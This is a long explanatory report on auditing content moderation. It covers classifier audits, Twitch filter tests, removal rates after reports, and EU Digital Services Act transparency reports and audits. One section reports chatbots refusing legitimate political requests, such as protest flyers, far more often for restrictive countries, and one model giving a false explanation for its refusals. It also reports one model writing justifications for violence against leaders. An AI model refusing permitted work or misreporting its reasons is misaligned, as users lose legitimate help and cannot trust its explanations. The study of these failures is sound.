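| User survey | Asks users about their experience | Problems worth investigating | Users misremember and seldom know why a post vanished |
| Scraping audit | Collects web pages automatically | What is on the site | Removed posts are already gone |
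| API audit | Exchanges data with the system through an interface for programs | How the system treats thousands of inputs | The company decides what the interface offers |
| Sock-puppet audit | Runs simulated user accounts | What a certain kind of user would experience | Simulated users only approximate real ones |
| Crowd-sourced audit | Collects data that real users donate, often through a browser extension | What people actually see | Volunteers may be untypical, and phones are hard to cover |

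An API (application programming interface) lets one program use another. Several companies sell access to their classifiers this way, so anyone who pays can test them.

Auditors learn more from API audits and simulated accounts when they use paired inputs, two texts that differ in a single feature. Suppose an auditor submits "My neighbour is gay" and "My neighbour is straight". If the first scores much higher, the changed word must be the reason. The pair doesn't show how often such sentences occur or how many posts the platform removes because of them.

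Donated data shows what appeared on real users' screens, but an auditor who only watches can't vary one feature at a time. The US newsroom The Markup used donated data to show that Facebook was still recommending health groups after promising to stop, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Getting under the hood of big tech* (2022).

Auditors can also report real posts that break the law and record what the platform does. This tests the whole moderation process, including any human reviewers, but only for posts that somebody has reported.

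### Five classifiers and five million queries

In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues audited five commercial services that score text for hate and abuse: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service, and Perspective, from Google's sister company Jigsaw. They sent the services more than five million queries between March and August 2024.

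The texts came from four public English-language datasets, each with roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless items. Civil Comments supplied 50,000 fairly long reader comments, and HateXplain supplied 14,000 short and often explicit posts. The other two datasets focus on veiled hate, which relies on stereotypes and insinuation. SBIC supplied 33,000 items written by people, and ToxiGen supplied 7,800 largely machine-written ones.

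In the first experiment, Hartmann and colleagues compared the services' classifications with the datasets' labels. Each cell below shows the false positive rate, then the share of hateful texts the service missed, both in percent.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8 / 8 | 44 / 20 | 13 / 25 | 7 / 52 |
| Google | 58 / 2 | 77 / 4 | 50 / 22 | 39 / 36 |
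| Microsoft | 20 / 28 | 61 / 10 | 32 / 42 | 16 / 64 |
| OpenAI | 17 / 26 | 41 / 9 | 9 / 53 | 6 / 33 (or 54) |
| Perspective | 3 / 21 | 42 / 21 | 22 / 55 | 1 / 75 |

(The paper gives OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen as 33 percent, but that doesn't fit the accuracy of 70 percent it reports for the same test. The accuracy implies a miss rate of about 54 percent.)

The services made different kinds of errors. Google's service flagged most of the harmless reader comments and almost all of the hateful ones. Perspective missed three-quarters of the veiled hate in ToxiGen but flagged almost none of its harmless sentences. Amazon's service did best on reader comments, but it flagged 44 percent of the harmless posts in HateXplain.

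Violations make up a much smaller share of posts on a live platform than of texts in these datasets. Perspective had the lowest false positive rate on reader comments, 3.3 percent, and a recall of 79 percent. If it performed equally well on the platform in the earlier example, where 5,000 of 1,000,000 posts break the rule, it would correctly flag about 4,000 posts and wrongly flag about 32,800, a precision of 11 percent. Precision on a real platform would probably be higher, because most harmless posts are about everyday topics and are easier to judge than the harmless texts in a hate speech dataset.

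Results also varied with the group a text was about. Hartmann and colleagues calculated how well each service's scores separated hateful from harmless texts about eight groups, on a scale where 100 percent is perfect and guessing scores about 50. On ToxiGen, OpenAI's service scored between 82 and 93 percent for all eight. Google's scored 41 percent for disabled people, 49 percent for Jews and 50 percent for Muslims, and Microsoft's scored 49 percent for LGBTQIA+ people. ToxiGen contained 200 hateful and 200 harmless sentences about Jews, and Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, including at least 185 harmless ones. Overall, the services were most accurate on texts about women. They were especially likely to miss hate against disabled, Asian and Latino people.

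### How the researchers traced errors to identity words

Error rates may differ between groups because the texts about one group are harder to classify or because the people who labelled them were biased, so uneven rates don't prove that a classifier reacts to the name of a group. The second experiment therefore used paired inputs. Hartmann and colleagues replaced words for minorities with words for the corresponding majority and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. Their 34 word pairs gave 25,738 pairs of artificial sentences and 9,190 pairs based on HateXplain posts.

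The word "gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. That could lift a harmless sentence from 0.35 to 0.59, past a threshold of 0.5. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised scores at every service. Words for women and Black people had a small effect, and words for Latinos mostly lowered scores. OpenAI's service was the least affected overall.

The third experiment used SHAP to find which words contributed to actual mistakes. SHAP hides different combinations of words in a sentence and works out each word's contribution from how the score changes. Words such as "gay", "jews" and "muslim" contributed heavily to false positives. For Google's service, 26 of the 50 strongest contributors were identity words. Two of the researchers then read 928 false positives and 1,086 misses. At four of the services, 15 to 27 percent of the false positives were neutral sentences in which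 the identity word had raised the score, compared with 6 percent at Perspective.

Two quite different experiments provide strong but incomplete evidence that moderation systems rely on identity words. Google's service wrongly flagged many texts about Muslims, yet swapping the identity words had little effect on its scores. The researchers suspect that related words such as "Islam", which they hadn't swapped, caused the errors.

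The reading also showed that some of the errors in the table come from wrong labels in the datasets. The researchers judged that 2 to 13 percent of the supposed false positives, depending on the service, were hateful, and that 7 to 12 percent of the supposed misses were harmless. They were unsure about many others.

### Are newer models better?

Jigsaw is retiring Perspective, and platforms are replacing classifiers like it with LLMs that read a written policy. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested whether LLMs better handle reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection. The study gave four moderation models and four general-purpose models 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. Members of the communities concerned had labelled the posts.

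The models' agreement with these annotators was close to chance, with a kappa between −0.10 and 0.30, and was lowest for the slur that Black communities have reclaimed. About 59 percent of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that labeled every post "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model beat that, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. WildGuard, an open model for screening conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

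Adding an explanation could raise a model's score without making it better at telling allowed posts from prohibited ones. When Chance and Chang told Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was allowed, its F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But it also became more lenient towards derogatory posts, much as it would have with a higher threshold for flagging posts.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models. The annotators assumed, as instructed, that the author belonged to the group, information a moderation system seldom has. WildGuard's makers also designed it to judge requests to a chatbot, not to interpret posts. And the models date from 2024, so the results may not hold for the models companies use now.

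Other recent studies also report both kinds of error. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) examined tweets in several languages and found that full automation would either remove a lot of harmless content or leave up a substantial share of hate speech. Most of the false alarms were offensive tweets that didn't attack a protected group. Such tweets made up 38 percent of those with the highest hate scores, so raising the threshold wouldn't have eliminated these false alarms. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) found that LLM moderators had trouble with subtle hate and implicit racial and gender bias.

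### Simulated accounts on Twitch

An API audit tests a classifier as its vendor sells it, without the rest of the moderation system. Test accounts get closer to what users experience, but a researcher who posts hate speech to test a filter may expose other people to it. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, searched 43 large platforms for ones where only the researchers would see the test posts and the moderation tools were advanced enough to be worth testing. They found two, Reddit and the streaming site Twitch.

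The researchers opened their own channels on Twitch. One automated account posted messages in the chat, another recorded which ones appeared, and a third received notices of those that Twitch's filter, AutoMod, had held back. The test used more than 107,000 comments from four datasets.

At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22 percent of the hateful comments and wrongly flagged about 16 percent of the harmless ones. In the two datasets of veiled hate, it caught only 6 or 7 percent. When the researchers replaced the ordinary names of groups with slurs in 110 offensive messages that AutoMod had missed, it blocked all of them, which suggests that it relies heavily on slurs to detect hate.

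Twitch's rules allow sensitive words in an empowering or affectionate sense when the intent is clear. Researchers had GPT-4o write harmless sentences, many of them educational, using 20 sensitive words and phrases. Twitch's AutoMod filter blocked 89.5 percent of them at a middle setting and 98.5 percent at the strictest. This is good evidence that AutoMod doesn't apply the rule as written. But the test used only 20 words and phrases, all chosen because they were sensitive, so it is weak evidence of how often real users run into the problem.

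Some messages neither appeared in the chat nor triggered a notice. The researchers suspect an earlier filter that Twitch doesn't document. This filter seems to have caught more than half of the hateful messages about sex, gender and sexuality, so even a carefully controlled test couldn't fully separate AutoMod's effects from those of the rest of Twitch's system.

### What happens to reported posts?

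HateAid's *Rights without reach* tested how platforms respond to reports. HateAid, a German organisation that supports people who face abuse online, reported 301 posts and comments on five platforms between April 2024 and July 2025. Its staff found some by searching, and others came from people who had asked it for help. Lawyers checked each one and kept only those that were very probably illegal, such as incitement to hatred, banned symbols and criminal insults.

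The platforms removed 44 percent of this content after a simple report in 2024 and 47 percent in 2025. HateAid also filed 134 complaints with the platforms about their decisions and took 50 cases to outside dispute bodies. After these steps, 57 percent of the content was gone. The next table shows the share each platform removed after a report and, where HateAid filed one, a complaint.

| Platform | 2024 | 2025 |
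|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 78% | 44% |
| Instagram | 52% | 40% |
| TikTok | 33% | 46% |
| YouTube | 38% | 28% |
| X | about 74% | about 74% |

HateAid describes the results as not representative, and the sample averages only about 30 items per platform per year. Even a random sample of that size gives a rate that can be off by 18 percentage points either way. If the items were spread evenly across platforms and years, chance could explain the changes at Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, but not Facebook's fall. HateAid points out that Facebook's fall came after Meta relaxed its rules in January 2025. The new rules shouldn't have affected illegal content, but HateAid found that Meta's platforms were leaving up remarks much like ones they had removed a year earlier.

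The study also measured only one kind of error, leaving illegal posts up. HateAid reported no lawful posts for comparison, so a platform that deleted everything anyone reported would have scored 100 percent. X had the highest removal rate and decided 70 percent of reports within an hour. It may have good software, or it may remove reported posts too readily, and we can't tell which from these figures. A future study could also report harsh but lawful posts, but that would risk getting innocent people's posts removed.

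### Ten models and a protest flyer

A chatbot's refusal to answer a legitimate request is the equivalent of a wrongful removal. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) used a form of paired input to measure such refusals. In March 2026 the Board asked ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI for the same things, including a protest flyer and a satirical limerick, about governments in ten places. Five of the places, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, actively punish criticism of the authorities, while the other five, including Chile, Japan and the United States, do not. The Board used seven prompts for each of four leaders or institutions per place, ran each combination five times, and collected 13,524 answers.

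The models refused 14 percent of the requests for a flyer or limerick about the permissive places and 34 percent of those about the restrictive ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16 and 59 percent, Gemini 3 Pro 1 and 30 percent, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 0 and 30 percent. GPT-5.2 showed almost no difference, with 23 and 24 percent, and Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash never refused. (One table in the study gives several models other rates, apparently because its rows are out of order.)

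The explanations for the refusals were unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and said it couldn't make one about any political leader, but it produced all five flyers requested against each of Donald Trump and King Charles.

The Board also asked the models to justify violence against leaders or to satirise it in verse. They refused more than 90 percent of these requests for both groups of places, but Gemini 3 Flash wrote a justification for violence 46 percent of the time. The Board didn't count these justifications as errors. A company whose rules forbid them would count them as misses, and by that standard Gemini 3 Flash, which never refused a flyer, had the most misses on this prompt.

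The significance of the 20-point gap depends on its cause, which the Board says it can't determine. The models may have absorbed restrictive laws from their training data, or their developers may have made them cautious about requests that could get somebody arrested. Such caution is easier to defend for a user in Thailand than for one in Australia, where the Board's requests came from. Taiwan also complicates the comparison, because it protects free speech but the models refused more requests about it than about any other permissive place. The test used only two prompts for critical material and covered ten places, so the gap might well be larger or smaller in a broader test.

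The Board has a stake in the subject. It is trying to extend its influence beyond Meta, according to Bell (2026) in *The Oversight Board Says Leading AI Models Might Be Restricting Free Expression*. However, it published its prompts and criteria, commissioned an outside review, and reported one of the wider gaps for Meta's own model. The Associated Press asked several AI companies for a response and got no immediate reply, according to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*.

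### Where black-box tests fall short

Outsiders rarely know what threshold a platform uses. In ToxiGen, Perspective scores a randomly chosen hateful sentence higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 83 percent of the time. At the audit's threshold, it missed 75 percent of the hateful sentences, but a customer with a lower threshold would probably have caught many more. A customer who sends flagged posts to human reviewers, as Jigsaw recommends, might also correct many of the false positives before removing anything. The audit therefore measured the classifier at one setting and did not measure how often any platform wrongly removes posts.

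Public test sets are also a problem because vendors can train on them. Jigsaw published Civil Comments, and its Perspective tool separated hateful from harmless texts far better there (97 percent on the same measure) than on the other three datasets (70 to 83 percent). An auditor who used only Civil Comments would have greatly overestimated how well Perspective works.

Results also go out of date. Hartmann and colleagues repeated their first two experiments after a few months and got consistent results, but several of the vendors don't disclose which version of a model is running. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a research group, tested chatbots in February 2024 and again in April 2025, and found that some had become more open. AI companies have also released newer models since the Oversight Board's test. Auditors can keep part of their test set private and rerun it after each update to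 track such changes.

Companies could also treat testers differently from ordinary users. Twitch repeatedly banned Shukla and colleagues' accounts, and the team had to create 30 developer accounts to finish. The researchers attributed the bans to anti-fraud measures, and nothing suggests that Twitch altered the results. But a company that recognised a tester could apply a stricter filter, and a black-box test alone couldn't reveal it. Comparing the results with data donated by ordinary users would help detect the difference.

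A test's setup can unintentionally produce answers that differ from those users get. The Oversight Board accessed the models through cloud services and switched off those services' additional safety filters, so a person using the companies' own apps might have received different answers.

Outside testers also face legal risks. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that their posts broke Twitch's terms of service and rely on a US court case, *Sandvig v. Barr*, for protection. Consumer Reports (2022) found that fear of lawsuits under anti-hacking and intellectual property laws significantly hinders good-faith research. The Ada Lovelace Institute says that platforms, including Facebook, have disrupted outside audits. Governments can also apply pressure. In December 2025, the United States imposed visa bans on HateAid's two leaders.

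### The case for deeper access, and the companies' objections

More access would close most of these gaps. Hartmann and colleagues want access to model weights and internal documentation so that researchers can find out why a classifier fails. An auditor measuring how often a moderation system fails would learn more from a random sample of removed posts that includes each post's score, the threshold at the time, and whether a person made the decision.

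Source code would probably help less. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that large platforms have enormous codebases that few engineers fully understand, and that harmful behaviour usually comes from the running system rather than a single bad line. It mentions an exception in which computer scientists reviewed the code of a forensic DNA analysis program and found an undisclosed function that dropped data and could wrongly link people to a sample.

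Companies object to outside scrutiny on grounds of security, trade secrets and privacy. If they disclose how a filter works, spammers and extremists can learn to get around it, and competitors can copy it. Facebook cited privacy in 2021 when it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political adverts through a browser extension installed by volunteers. It said the tool also gathered information about people who hadn't agreed to take part.

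These are reasonable objections to publishing everything, but they are weaker against controlled access. Researchers can work on a secure system that doesn't let them copy data, or a trusted third party can examine the model and report only the results. Error rates for each language don't reveal anyone's private posts and are of little use to a competitor. Perspective's owner published performance figures, guidance on thresholds and some information about its training data, and in 2021 the service was still handling 500 million requests a day. For removed posts, privacy is the hardest of the three objections to answer, because some contain what a victim wanted taken down, such as a home address or an intimate picture.

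### Researcher access under Article 40

The DSA makes some of this access a legal right. Under Article 40, researchers can request non-public data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content, and to assess how well the companies' countermeasures work. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025.

The researcher applies to a national regulator and must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding and show that the data will be secure. If the regulator in the platform's home country approves, it sends the platform a request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it doesn't have the data or because access would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. The rules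 list archives of moderated content and data on moderation systems as examples of what researchers may request. A university team could therefore ask for a sample of removed posts, which outside audits have lacked.

A separate provision covers public data, which excludes removed posts. Researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, can request this data from the platform without going through a regulator. Platforms have been slow to comply even with this provision. In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had made access to public data too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million under the DSA, partly for obstructing researchers, and objected to terms of service that forbid researchers to scrape public data.

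Article 40 leaves two of the obstacles in place. It covers only very large platforms and search engines. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw, as a separate company, had no such duty for Perspective, even though Google did for its own services. Article 40 also grants a right to data but not to experiment, so researchers who send test messages through their own accounts, as the Twitch team did, still risk breaking the platform's terms.

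## Do platforms' own moderation figures hold up when checked?

Until researchers obtain samples of removed posts under Article 40, most of what the public knows about moderation comes from the platforms' own published figures. When checked, some of these figures accurately count what a company did, while others don't match the same company's entries in a public database. Even the accurate figures don't measure how many decisions were right.

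Google began publishing transparency reports in 2010 with one on government requests, and by 2018 and 2019 the major platforms were also publishing figures on how they enforced their own rules. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, a study of EU audit reports, explains that nobody could verify these figures because the companies under scrutiny also held the evidence. Each company also chose its own categories, so outsiders couldn't even compare platforms.

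### What EY confirmed in 2022

Meta promised an independent audit of its enforcement figures in August 2020 (Sarang, 2020, *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics*). It chose EY in May 2021 and published the result in May 2022. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Q3 2021* (2021), none of its peers was voluntarily undergoing anything similar.

EY's opinion on the last quarter of 2021 covered Meta's internal controls and five metrics: prevalence, the amount of content Meta acted on, the share of that content Meta found before users reported it (the "proactive rate"), appeals, and restored content. EY inspected evidence, recalculated figures and questioned the staff responsible. Meta (2022) says one of its controls is to compute each metric at least twice, once in the measurement system and once with separate validation scripts.

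Auditing a platform's moderation figures reveals little about whether its moderation decisions were correct. According to the audited table in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022), Facebook acted on 17.4 million pieces of content as hate speech and found 95.9 percent of them (the proactive rate) before any user reported them. If a faulty classifier had deleted a million harmless posts among the 17.4 million, the total would still be correct, because it counts what Facebook did. Those deletions would even have raised the proactive rate slightly, because software found the posts before anyone reported them.

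Prevalence comes closer to measuring quality, but it depends on labels from Meta's reviewers. If they all misread a rule the same way, a perfect recalculation would reproduce their mistake. EY explicitly gave no assurance over how Meta identified, labelled or acted on violating content. It also gave no opinion on Meta's description of its methods. According to that description, the prevalence samples leave out some languages and parts of the apps.

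The audit still makes it much less likely that Meta invented or badly miscalculated that quarter's figures. When Meta published the opinion, it also committed to reporting the accuracy of its decisions, which it began to do three years later.

### Two public records of the same decisions

The DSA replaced voluntary reporting with two compulsory records. The first is the periodic transparency report. Under Article 15(1)(e), it must give indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation. Very large platforms report twice a year and must break the accuracy indicators down by official EU language. (Arabic isn't one of the 24, so even a complete report could omit the kind of failure described in the leaked Facebook documents.)

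The second record is a public database of statements of reasons, the notices platforms must send users when they restrict content or accounts. Since September 2023, platforms have also sent copies to the European Commission. Each entry gives details such as the type of restriction, the grounds for it, and whether software detected the content or made the decision. Readers can check whether the entries match the totals in the platform's report, but they can't judge whether a removal was right because the entries don't include the post.

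Early reports used different formats and categories, which made them hard to check. The European Commission therefore imposed a common template for data collected from 1 July 2025. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* (2026) describes it as a set of machine-readable files with 15 mandatory content categories and breakdowns by month and country. The first reports, covering the second half of 2025, were due at the end of February 2026, and a second round followed in August. The reports' categories match those of the DSA Transparency Database, which makes consistency checks possible at scale, according to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

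### What do platforms mean by accuracy?

Before the template, platforms defined accuracy in incompatible ways, as Tech Policy Press' *Is the Digital Services Act truly a transparency machine* found in 2024. TikTok's error rate was the share of videos and adverts it reinstated after an appeal, and it counted everything else as accurate. X reported the share of all suspensions it overturned, including those not made by software. Google checked a sample of decisions. Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat mostly described their systems in words.

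Instagram published an "automation overturn rate" of 8.4 percent, while TikTok reported 98.6 percent accuracy. TikTok counts a wrongful removal as accurate if nobody appeals it, so these figures don't show that its software was better than Instagram's.

The template asks every platform for accuracy, precision and recall. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the results for eight platforms but don't explain how each platform calculated them. The figures themselves contain a clue. For every violation in a set of test items, a system produces on average 1 − recall misses and recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision wrongful removals. If a platform calculated all three figures on the same items, the share of those items that broke a rule must therefore be

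(1 − accuracy) ÷ (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision)

The last column of the table gives the result of this calculation.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
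| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

Facebook's figures are consistent with a test on something like ordinary posts, nearly all of them harmless, which would explain how it could report 100 percent accuracy (after rounding) while missing almost half the violations. TikTok's figures are consistent with a test on posts that nearly all broke a rule, perhaps ones its software had already flagged. Facebook's higher accuracy is therefore not evidence that its system is better. TikTok's recall is also much less impressive if its test left out violations that its software failed to detect.

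YouTube reported that its automation caught one to two of every thousand violations. Its accuracy is almost the same as a system that removed nothing would have scored on the same items. For adverts, YouTube reported a recall of 99.96 percent. The near-zero figure may be a mistake, or YouTube may have used a definition under which hardly any violation counts as caught by software. YouTube also gave ranges in its automation data where the template required single values.

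Snapchat either calculated its precision, recall and accuracy figures on different sets of decisions or got at least one of them wrong. With a precision of 94 percent and a recall of 95 percent, accuracy can't fall below about 89.6 percent, whatever the mix of posts, but Snapchat reports a lower figure.

Meta's figures show how much reported accuracy can depend on which decisions are counted. Meta put the precision of its automated systems in the EU at 96 percent on Facebook and 97 percent on Instagram. For part of the same period, it also reported that about one in ten removals worldwide was wrong. Both could be true, because the first figures cover only automated moderation in the EU, while the second covers all removals worldwide.

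The breakdowns by language were also incomplete. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages and X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Country figures can't show, for example, whether a classifier works worse in Dutch than in French in Belgium. Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of content.

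### Comparing the reports with the database

*From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) tested Instagram's first four DSA reports, which predate the template. It checked whether the totals matched the sum of their parts, whether the reports matched the database, and whether figures stayed comparable from one report to the next.

In the first report, the listed categories accounted for only 4.9 million of 76.3 million removals. The other 71.4 million appeared only in a total "including other violations". By the fourth report, the unexplained remainder had shrunk to under 150,000. The initial gap looks more like a result of poor categories than bad arithmetic, since the first report had no line for spam and the second listed 29.6 million spam removals.

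Spam also accounts for much of the 91 percent fall in total removals between the first and fourth reports, which Instagram didn't explain. Without spam and unlisted violations, the four totals are about 4.9, 6.0, 5.7 and 3.4 million, a fall of about 30 percent from first to last.

The discrepancies in the account figures are harder to excuse. Instagram's second report listed 15.4 million terminated accounts, but the database had 9.0 million matching entries. The third report listed 18.0 million, and the database had 12.6 million. In the fourth period the gap reversed, with 18.5 million in the report and 23.7 million in the database. The reports refer to "terminations" and the database to "restrictions", which may include temporary suspensions. That could explain why the database had more entries in the fourth period, but not why it had millions fewer in the previous two.

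Trujillo and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale in May 2026. They compared the first reports in the common template with all 630 million statements that eight platforms submitted during the same six months. The next table shows, in millions, the actions platforms took on their own initiative against violations of their terms. The two columns should roughly agree.

| Platform | Transparency report | Database |
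|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 | 183.9 |
| Instagram | 55.9 | 53.1 |
| Pinterest | 184.3 | 168.6 |
| TikTok | 258.7 | 169.2 |
| YouTube (user content) | 30.0 | 0.2 |
| X | 20.9 | none |
| Snapchat | 19.8 | 0.7 |
| LinkedIn | 4.0 | 0.15 |

Instagram's two figures now differ by only about 5 percent, and Facebook's by 7 percent. TikTok's report includes nearly 90 million more actions than the database. Late submissions probably can't account for this gap, which is a third of the total. TikTok submitted statements with a median delay of 17.6 days and sent none on 36 days, but a delay of two or three weeks mostly moves entries from one period to the next, and late entries from the previous period partly make up for those lost at the end.

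One legitimate reason for a report to exceed the database is that the DSA requires no statement of reasons for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which roughly means spam. A platform that deletes a lot of spam could therefore comply with the law and still show a large gap. The comparison doesn't separate spam from other removals, so nobody can tell how much of the gap at YouTube, Snapchat or LinkedIn is due to spam.

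### Mistakes and differences of definition

Some other mismatches clearly come from definitions. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but didn't mark a single statement in the database as fully automated. YouTube's two counts of actions against adverts agreed to within 2 percent, but the share it described as automated was far higher in the report than in the database. The teams that fill in the two records probably disagree about what counts as automated when software and people both play a part. Trujillo and colleagues ask the Commission for clearer definitions.

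The discrepancies in Snapchat's figures seem to come from both a difference of definition and missing data. Snapchat attributed 1.76 million actions to notices of illegal content in its database entries, but only 2,961 in its report. It may have entered ordinary user reports as legal notices. But misclassification can't explain why the database has only 2.45 million entries in total, about 17 million fewer than the report.

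X's database entries are the least credible. Almost all of its 218,000 statements describe the content as "synthetic media", although the site is full of short texts. X marked nearly all the decisions as manual, yet dated them to the day the content appeared. It submitted almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period, and its later statements had a median delay of about a month. It has submitted statements only about illegal content, but the law also requires them for violations of a platform's own terms. X's transparency report, however, was among the best of the eight, and Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams prepare the report and the database entries.

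A few figures are clearly wrong even without comparing them with other records. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people, and X reported more moderators who speak English than moderators in total. Automated checks could have caught both errors before publication, and Trujillo and colleagues recommend making such checks compulsory.

Agreement between the two records would still be weak evidence of good moderation. If a platform wrongly removed a post but recorded the removal correctly in both, the study would not detect the mistake.

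### Fifty million reversed decisions

In February 2026 the European Commission announced that platforms had reversed almost 50 million moderation decisions in two years. Users had appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures and won 30 percent of the time (European Commission, *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions*, 2026).

The total number of decisions is less certain. heise online's *50 million times right* puts the database at over 3.6 billion statements from 266 platforms, but Zornetta had earlier counted over nine billion. A running total can't fall, so the two must count different things. By the lower count, users appealed about one decision in 22 and platforms reversed about one in 73. By the higher count, users appealed about one in 55 and platforms reversed about one in 180. These ratios are rough because the appeals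 and the database don't cover exactly the same decisions and the database has large gaps.

The Commission presents the reversals as a success for users' rights. A Commission spokesperson had earlier used a similar figure to answer American accusations of censorship, according to PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act*. In the second half of 2024, users challenged 16 million removals by TikTok and Meta and won 35 percent of the time. A critic could cite the same numbers as evidence that platforms remove too much. The numbers don't give an error rate, because people who appeal aren't a random sample.

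It is also unclear how many of the reversals the DSA caused. Platforms were already correcting mistakes before the DSA applied, often without an appeal. In the single quarter that EY audited, Facebook restored 54.1 million pieces of content worldwide that it had removed as spam, although users had appealed only 21,600 spam decisions. The right to take a dispute to an outside body is more distinctive to the DSA, but few people use it. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned 52 percent of the decisions in the cases they closed.

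### What the auditors said about the reports

The DSA's compulsory audits also cover transparency reports. Zornetta read the first 19 audit reports, published in late 2024, and compared their conclusions on each reporting duty. Auditors found twelve services fully compliant with the basic duty in Article 15(1), three partly compliant and three not compliant, and reached no conclusion on LinkedIn.

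Some of the figures platforms published were wrong. Deloitte applied Zalando's own methods to the fashion retailer's internal data and got different figures from those Zalando had published. Booking.com, the travel site, misreported how many government orders it had received about illegal products. Meta admitted to miscalculating figures about its moderators in two reports. Most of the other faults were omissions. For example, Facebook and Instagram left out restrictions on users' ability to earn money, and X gave no error rates for its automated systems.

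LinkedIn had no documented list of the systems and steps behind its figures. Deloitte couldn't design another way to check them, so it didn't say whether they were right. Without a way to trace how it produced the figures, LinkedIn couldn't be very sure of them either.

The findings support a somewhat weaker claim than Zornetta's conclusion that transparency reports can't be relied on even when the law requires them. Auditors passed 12 of the 19 services on the basic duty, and an omission from a report doesn't make its other figures false. But a pass is less reassuring than it appears, because most auditors relied heavily on the companies' own processes and documents.

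The database had similar problems. Of the 17 services that had to submit statements of reasons, ten fully complied. YouTube sent 14 percent of its statements later than the four-day benchmark used in its audit, and Zalando sent some several weeks late. Auditors gave no verdict on Facebook and Instagram because the Commission was investigating them.

X was among the ten that passed. Its transparency report for the period listed 19,828 automated actions against violations of its terms, but none of its statements in the database mentioned automation. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, seems to have checked that X submitted statements, but not whether they were complete. Few of the auditors systematically compared a platform's report with its database entries, although both were public.

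## What does the EU's compulsory audit require, and what has it concluded?

The yearly audit under Article 37 of the DSA covers all the obligations that apply to a very large platform or search engine, about 70 for a typical Google service. Only a few of these concern transparency reports and statements of reasons. In the second round of audits, published in late 2025, 19 of 23 services got a negative overall opinion, although only 6 percent of auditors' conclusions on individual obligations were negative. The main reason for this gap is that a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative.

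### From the contract to the risk analysis

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the audit procedure, which one obligation can illustrate. Article 16(5) of the DSA requires a platform to tell anyone who reports illegal content, without undue delay, what it decided and how to challenge the decision.

The platform first chooses an auditor and checks that it meets the law's conditions on independence and expertise. The platform may hire several firms, for instance if one understands algorithms and another fundamental rights. The platform and the auditor then sign an agreement that lists every obligation the audit covers and sets the dates and a procedure for settling disputes. This agreement becomes an annex to the audit report.

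Before any testing starts, the platform must give the auditor a description of its internal controls, the checks it runs on itself to stay within the law. The description must include the benchmarks the platform uses and all its present and past measurements. For Article 16(5), these might be a target of replying within 48 hours and a weekly record of how often the platform met it. The auditor can then ask for any other data it needs, including personal data. It can also interview staff, visit offices and use the platform's test environments. This access extends to contractors, so the auditor could read the training material that an outsourcing firm gives its moderators. The platform may not influence the auditor's methods.

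On paper, this gives auditors much more access than researchers get under Article 40. An auditor could ask for a sample of removed posts without a regulator's approval.

Next, the auditor estimates the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion on each obligation. Inherent risk comes from the service and how people use it. A platform that receives a million reports a week is more likely to leave some unanswered than one that receives a hundred. Control risk is the chance that the platform's own checks don't prevent or correct an error in time, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too.

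In accounting textbooks, the risk of a wrong conclusion is the inherent risk multiplied by the control risk and the detection risk. If these are 50, 40 and 25 percent, the result is 5 percent. If the controls turn out to be poor and the control risk is really 80 percent, the auditor has to halve the detection risk to stay at 5 percent, by doing more or better tests. In practice these numbers would be guesses, but the reasoning explains why auditors look at a company's controls before deciding how much else to check.

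### Whose yardstick?

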